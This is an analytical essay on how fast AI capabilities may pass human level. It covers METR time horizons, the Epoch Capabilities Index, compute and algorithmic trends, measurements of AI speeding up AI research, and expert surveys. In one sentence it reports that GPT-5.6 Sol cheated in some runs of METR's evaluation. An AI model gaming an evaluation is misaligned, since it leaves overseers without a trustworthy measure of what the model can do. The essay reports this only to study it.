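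Tacit knowledge is what people know about their work but have never written down, such as which supplier exaggerates or which patient plays down pain. Tests leave it out because they have to give everyone the same information. An AI that reads a firm's messages and sits in on its meetings could pick up much of what a long-serving employee knows, and every copy could then use it. But a transcript would not contain the parts that come from handling materials or from years of trust between colleagues. New employees lack this knowledge too, so it protects experienced staff more than it protects people in general.

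### Wanting a person anyway

People can also keep work because others want a human to do it. Phones can now beat the world chess champion, but spectators still follow human championships. This advantage differs from one of skill if a customer would still pay more for the human when the results were identical. In that case, better AI will not remove the advantage, and it could outlast a takeoff of any speed.

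Such preferences may be weaker than people expect. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But people may care much more about having a human there when they hear a cancer diagnosis than when they talk about a charity for ten minutes.

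The law can require human accountability whatever customers prefer. A doctor who signs off a diagnosis can lose a licence, and an AI cannot. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs even after AI can do the work equally well at the same cost. But requiring a signature can reduce accuracy if the person who signs can also change the answer. In the checker example, human review lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.5%.

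Human approval can also slow AI progress if AI companies require it in their own research. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. People can keep that role for as long as the company requires it, but a company that fears falling behind a competitor could drop the requirement very quickly.

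## What capability trends imply for the speed beyond human level

How long people keep their remaining advantages depends partly on how fast AI is improving now. The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%. METR pays people with relevant skills to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

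odds of success = (H ÷ t)^b

H is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time; t is how long the task takes a human; and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster Please), and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

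| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours, at the edge of what METR could measure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on a newer set of tasks |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, because a model that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a worker. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes both figures from METR's data file, shows that the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes.

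The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that we have no data on how models do at 95% or 99% reliability. We can make a rough estimate by extending the curve. For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply a b of about 0.59. The last column of the table shows how long each horizon would take to reach 12 hours if all of them doubled every four months.

| Success rate | Task length for Opus 4.6 | Time until this horizon reaches 12 hours |
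|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | Already there |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 13 months |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 21 months |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 3.7 years |

The bottom row is a long extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks in the test would hide a 99% success rate. The delays could also be shorter, because the 80% horizon has moved in jumps. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview, more than three times the figure for Opus 4.6. Still, the calculation shows how people could stay more dependable than AI at day-long tasks for years after AI first completed half of them.

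### From doubling times to years

The horizon has to double about 7.4 times to grow from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. How long that takes depends on which doubling time we use.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | One hour to one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, in METR's figures from January 2026 | 1.8 years |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026, as Faisal reports it | 2.2 years |
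| 4 months | Several other readings from 2026 | 2.5 years |
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 4.2 years |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. Going from a work week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. At the older rate of 207 days per doubling, the same growth takes a little over three years. Both would be fast by the standards of earlier technologies, but far slower than the minutes to days that Bostrom means by a fast takeoff.

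The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, and Metavert lists 49 minutes on the new ones.

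By spring 2026 the new set was also too easy. Lee explains that METR places a model's horizon between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so it needs some of each. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence of the model's limits, and METR's 95% interval ran from about 5 hours to 60 or more. That range spans about three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

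Small scoring decisions greatly affect the measured time horizon at this end of the range. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of its runs when METR tested it in June 2026. Its horizon is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes, so I wouldn't include either number in a trend line.

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But METR only estimated how long people would need for the new tasks. Measuring this would mean paying enough people to spend weeks on each task, which would be very expensive. The longer the time horizon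 gets, the more it depends on such estimates.

### Why the horizon is shorter in real work

The people METR timed were skilled but often new to the particular problem. Naam notes that a specialist might finish some of the tasks up to ten times as fast, so a "week-long" task could be half a day's work for the person who would normally do it. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at the current pace AI would match the specialists about a year after it matched the skilled newcomers. That year is one rough estimate of how long AI would take to cross the upper part of the human range in software.

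METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task requires working with or against anyone else, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. He adds that METR measured human times on a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

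That goes too far, because AI companies have begun to publish results from real work, and there we can see improvement as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks that were twice as long. If another doubling reduced success by about as much, agents would complete roughly a quarter of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, close to their success rate in March on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. That would mean the length of tasks agents could complete at a given success rate doubled about twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months. This is my own rough estimate from four numbers, but it agrees well with METR's trend.

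Naam reads the same data much less favourably because he looks at 80% success. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google's. Benchmark-based forecasts put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 33 times his figure. He also finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

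Both readings can be right. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. The mix of work may also have changed. OpenAI warns that staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). If researchers delegate harder problems each month, the success rate understates progress. But Naam's number is more relevant to who keeps their job, because an employer who has to check everything still needs the employee.

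### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover mostly software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, since Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks at once. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and finds the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because hard and easy benchmarks share one scale, Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test, and the index doesn't stop rising when one benchmark becomes too easy.

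The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI tests for such changes by fitting eight curves to four versions of the record. One version fills in the days between record-breaking models, because otherwise a company that released small improvements more often would appear to be progressing faster. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

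Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months, so the two measures show much the same pace. They are not independent, since the same models produced both trends, but it is reassuring that a broad index and a narrow test give similar results.

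A steady rate is some evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun by late 2026, at least among public models. Progress may have sped up inside Anthropic, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi expected this result but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

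The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, hardly faster than Epoch AI's public one.

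### What pays for the trends, and whether it will run out

Rapid growth in inputs underlies these trends. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency vary more, from about threefold to tenfold a year.

These estimates differ mainly because researchers hold different things fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The 4.5-month doubling in Chan and colleagues' example equals 6.3-fold a year. A measure based on predicting text tends to give low estimates because it leaves out most of what companies gain by training a model further on mathematics or programming. Measures based on the abilities of finished models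 include those gains, but some also count progress from better data or from gains that depend on scale.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters if the supply of chips stops growing. Suppose time horizons follow effective compute and double every four months, while training computing power grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, software accounts for about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time would lengthen to about 9.5 months if computing power stopped growing. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, software accounts for about 60%, and the doubling time would lengthen to about 6.6 months.

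Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027, because AI companies are running out of ways to improve models with little extra computing power. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, which at first took up a tiny share of training. A company that uses 1% of its training computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by raising the total 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

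Reinforcement learning also appears to need enormous increases in computing power to improve results. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that a 10,000-fold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning improved scores about as much as a 100-fold increase in the computing power spent on each answer. Letting a model think for longer is therefore more efficient, but the company has to pay for it every time someone uses the model.

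One reply to Ord is that progress has not slowed yet. METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, and METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within twelve months. METR was not confident in this view, however, and said its assessment of these limits had changed several times during the investigation. Ord predicted a slowdown only from 2027, so neither observation contradicts him. A stronger reply is that algorithms may have improved. Ord's estimate describes the methods of 2024, and if companies have since learned to get more out of each attempt a model makes, the old charts overstate how much computing power is needed.

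Whatever the exact exchange rate, I think tenfold increases that add almost nothing to the total can't continue once the thing being increased makes up most of it. But progress could slow without stopping. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to eight, going from week-long to year-long tasks would take a little under four years instead of 20 months.

### How falling prices turn parity into replacement

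An AI that matches a professional at a hundred times the professional's price changes very little at first. How soon it becomes the cheaper option depends on how fast its price falls:

years until equal cost = log(AI's cost ÷ person's cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. An AI that starts out a hundred times as expensive as a person would match the person's price in about two years at the slowest of these rates, 14 months at the median and eight months at the fastest. On this evidence, people could remain cheaper for a year or two after AI surpasses them in skill, or for less time if the AI is cheap to begin with.

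Those price falls were for work that earlier models could already do, and companies may not be able to repeat them at the frontier. Total spending can also rise while the price of a fixed ability falls, because customers use more AI and give it harder work. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent time cost about $53, which is already within the range of professional wages. However, an agent can achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person can.

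The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a better comparison that METR has proposed. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

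Six models each got up to $10,000 per run to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when checked. The human cost is a guess based largely on interviews with two contributors, and stronger models have appeared since. But in this test AI was more cost-effective than people only for the first small improvement, which suggests that as AI prices fall, AI may take over a job starting with its cheapest parts.

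### Whether the lines continue past human level

None of these scales has a point marked "human level", not even METR's, whose unit is an hour of human work. People fail long tasks too, and METR counts only the times of those who succeed. A model that completes half of all 40-hour tasks may therefore be better or worse than a skilled programmer, depending on how many programmers would have finished them. A task that nobody can do has no human time, so METR's scale can't measure progress on tasks beyond human ability.

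The ECI has no human reference point either. Epoch AI set its scale using two AI models, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of an ordinary professional, and we can't tell from its score how many more points it needs.

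*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that we can only say AI is speeding up if we have a scale on which every step is the same size, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The same models improve linearly on the ECI and tenfold a year in time horizon, and neither curve is the true shape of progress. So I would trust a trend more to predict which tasks AI will do next than to predict how far beyond us it will be in 2030.

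Progress could also slow near human level, because so much of the training and testing depends on people. This is a problem for work that needs judgement, but much less so for chess, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

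Those results show that AI was still behind, so for now it has plenty of room to improve with human graders. But rewarding a model for agreeing with human judges teaches it to imitate them, including their mistakes. Once its judgement is better than theirs, it will lose points wherever it disagrees with them.

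## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the companies that build it should notice first, because they use their newest models before anyone else can. They now publish several figures on how much of their own work AI does. Most of these figures measure the amount of work done, which can rise much faster than research progresses.

### What the companies count

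Anthropic's best-known figure is AI's share of the code that the company approves, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, as Chan and colleagues report. Cunningham and colleagues cite a second Anthropic figure, that the number of lines each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures count lines equally, whether they test an existing program or implement a new training method. An engineer who used to write a short script may also now accept a much longer one from Claude.

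Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which means Claude does the work with only high-level supervision from a person. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that a higher category on the same chart, for research that AI completes entirely by itself, is empty. Claude nonetheless collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which may give too much credit to AI.

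OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's count, a person had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam adds that agents completed only 86% of the shortest tasks, those under 15 minutes, without help. These data are compatible with OpenAI's claim, since interns need help too, but a researcher who has to help an agent every few hours can't leave it to run a project.

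How the companies use their chips may be more revealing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI must think the agents are worth running fewer experiments. But OpenAI did not publish the share itself. It must have started at 1% or less, and could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

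### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

The best-known controlled test of AI coding tools is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

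The tools in that trial are long outdated, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about developers today. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because most newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues list two such figures from spring 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey in May reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and Anthropic's staff reported gains of about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview.

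By October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their rating a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

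Even an accurate self-report of time saved can overstate the value of AI's help. A researcher who asks Claude for twenty charts may get them in a twentieth of the time she would need to draw them herself. But if she would have drawn only the two most important ones without Claude, the time saved on the other eighteen counts only if she needed them.

Research also needs more than researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of what goes into it, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. In their model, a company that spends its money well will find that each input's share of spending is also its weight in research effort. With a weight of one third, making staff four times as productive gives:

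research effort = 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as much

Twelvefold productivity would give about 2.3 times as much. These figures assume that the weight stays at one third. The gain is smaller if experiments become the bottleneck as labour becomes abundant, and larger if AI also designs experiments that need fewer chips. A company's staff could therefore feel that AI had transformed their work while the company was developing AI only about twice as fast.

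### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its researchers examined the company's data on training runs, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

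METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers, with few fully autonomous contributions. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The effect on software research may be larger than that. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software and computing power each produced about half of AI progress. If the half that comes from computing power continued at its old pace, the other half must have tripled for the total to double:

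0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

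Anthropic's own estimates rose over the same months. In a public report in August, the company said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Zvi lists the estimates that followed: at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and then METR's 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of this rise comes from adding newer models to the data, so it does not show that research sped up by that much between September and November.

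A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's central guesses, which put AI's part at 1.8, are too close to two to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The range is wide, from 1.3 to 3, even before separating out AI's share.

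Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter article by an OpenAI employee, describes two objections to METR's report, whose sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The first is that the published report lacks rigour, which is hard to dispute when so much of the evidence is missing. The second is that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models have improved.

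METR's finding answers only part of the second objection. It rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can also buy chips for experiments and for running its agents. More chips for agents would be part of AI's contribution, but more chips for experiments could speed a company up without any help from AI. METR presumably took this into account when it settled on 80%, but readers can't see how.

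### How strong the loop has to be

AI progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate on its own. For example, if Anthropic's staff adopt a much better AI assistant, their research speeds up once and may then stay at the new pace.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much each improvement in AI has to add to research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition builds on the research equation and multiplies three quantities:

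returns to research × capability gained from better algorithms × research effort gained from capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r, the returns to research, is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models gain about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training computing power (about 6.5 points for every increase by a factor of e, about 2.72). They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing power.

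The third quantity is the one nobody has measured, so they solve for it:

1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) > 1

The gain per point therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. If this calibration is right, the loop could sustain itself only if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

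To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI had no effect at the start and a fourfold effect at the end, the average gain was:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

That is below the threshold, although Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

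### How much the answer can move

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold improvement a year for the first stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all stages together. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the surge in spending on coding agents makes research effort grow faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

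| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

In the third row, the estimated gain of 9% is above the threshold, so the same data would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But the inputs in that row are inconsistent with each other. The best ECI score rises by about 15 points a year. At 6.5 points per factor of e, effective compute must grow about tenfold a year to produce that rise. If algorithms supplied all of that growth, training compute could not have grown at all, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown four- to fivefold a year.

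If algorithms improve tenfold a year and computing power grows 4.5-fold, the same 15 points come from a much larger increase in effective compute, so each e-fold increase adds only about 3.9 points. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (2.1 × 3.9), or about 12%. The same correction to the first row gives about 17%. The estimate of 9% is below both thresholds, so if that estimate is right, the conclusion that the loop was too weak is stronger than the table suggests.

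The average of 9% per point could easily be wrong. It is based on equating a fourfold gain in staff productivity with a fourfold gain in research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, research effort grew only about 1.6-fold, and the average falls to about 3% per point. But an average since early 2025 would not show a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

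The October polls offer weak evidence about the size of the latest gains. If Anthropic's staff became twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model, and this doubled research effort, the gain per point exceeded 15% provided the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. If labour makes up only a third of research effort, the models would have to be less than 1.5 points apart for the gain to exceed 15%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the distance, and the polls are too unreliable to show whether the gain was that large.

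Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain without asking staff, by calculating how many extra copies of the old model would match a more capable one. Older data suggest that a gain of one ECI point equals running 15% to 30% more copies. The extra copies raise research effort in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share were 20%, one more point would raise research effort by 3% to 6%.

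To reach 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI even at the upper end of the range, and at the lower end its whole budget would fall just short. The companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. The exchange rate between points and copies comes from a 2023 report and may be badly out of date. A model that has the right idea can also be worth more than any number of copies that don't, in which case this method underestimates the gain from capability.

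### Naam's argument that the loop is far too weak

Naam argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' 9% would have to rise only about 1.7-fold to reach 15%. Most of the difference could come from how one counts labour's contribution. Giving labour a weight of one third results in 3% per point, which would have to rise about fivefold, the bottom of Naam's range.

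Naam's main evidence is the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's real research tasks, where agents reached 80% success only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. An AI that did research alone would have to complete many tasks in sequence over weeks or months, and Naam concludes that the companies are far from this. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his other reasons: research has diminishing returns, further progress needs exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign that AI progress was speeding up.

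The reliability data are strong evidence against full automation soon, but much weaker evidence about how strong the loop is today. An agent that fails one time in five can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can spot the failures quickly. METR found that most of AI's contribution at Anthropic came from this kind of assistance. The loop can therefore grow stronger while people remain in it, and Naam himself expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with other technologies.

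METR's report also weakens his last reason. Naam wrote in September, when the public record showed steady progress, and METR's evidence of acceleration came out in November. The two estimates are hard to reconcile if the acceleration lasts. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the arithmetic of Fermi's pile applies to long-run growth. If L is the strength of the loop as a fraction of what it needs to sustain itself, and outside inputs keep growing as before, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of effective compute by:

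1 ÷ (1 − L)

Naam estimates that L is between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. If AI has permanently raised Anthropic's pace 1.8-fold, L is about 0.44 and would have to be only 2.3 times as high for the loop to sustain itself.

But a weak loop can also produce a large, temporary speed-up. When a company first gives all its researchers a capable assistant, research effort jumps, and progress runs above its long-run rate until the easier discoveries are used up. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, so METR had only about a year of data, which is too little to tell whether the speed-up will last. If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, Anthropic's progress should slow again even as its models improve.

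According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The rising costs suggest that some of the acceleration came from increased spending, an outside input that could run short. Ideas becoming harder to find does not by itself push r below 1.

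The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became very good at. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks much of AI research likewise consists of making many easy improvements, which takes persistence and very broad knowledge.

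Patel may well be right about the easy improvements, and if so, the loop could strengthen quickly. But testing a new architecture takes much longer than checking a proof, and easy improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents working alone on algorithms often hit diminishing returns quickly, so a burst of automated discoveries might speed up progress for a year without raising L for long.

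Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate. Both papers came out before METR's report on Anthropic.

Even if the loop never sustains itself, a lasting doubling of the pace of AI progress would halve how long people keep any remaining lead. Noahpinion's introduction to Naam's essay similarly argues that AI is improving so fast that it will probably be far beyond people in most respects by 2040, with or without an intelligence explosion.

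AI companies could directly measure how much more researchers achieve with better models. Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that would give researchers models of different capability at random and compare what they achieve, to estimate the gain from an extra ECI point. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that assign resources to teams at random. These would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

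## What surveys and forecasters expect

The measurements from AI companies fit both a feedback loop that fades and one that takes off. Surveys ask people directly how likely they think such outcomes are. The answers show what informed people believe, though none of these people has seen a takeoff.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked the experts to assume that machines could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30. The median estimates were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

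The groups disagreed a good deal about the longer period. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 90% for 30 years, while the most-cited authors in AI gave 50%. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. The 75% therefore depends heavily on answers from people who already took the idea seriously.

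AI Impacts has asked larger samples. Its starting point is more demanding, since machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the median answers from three rounds:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
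| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

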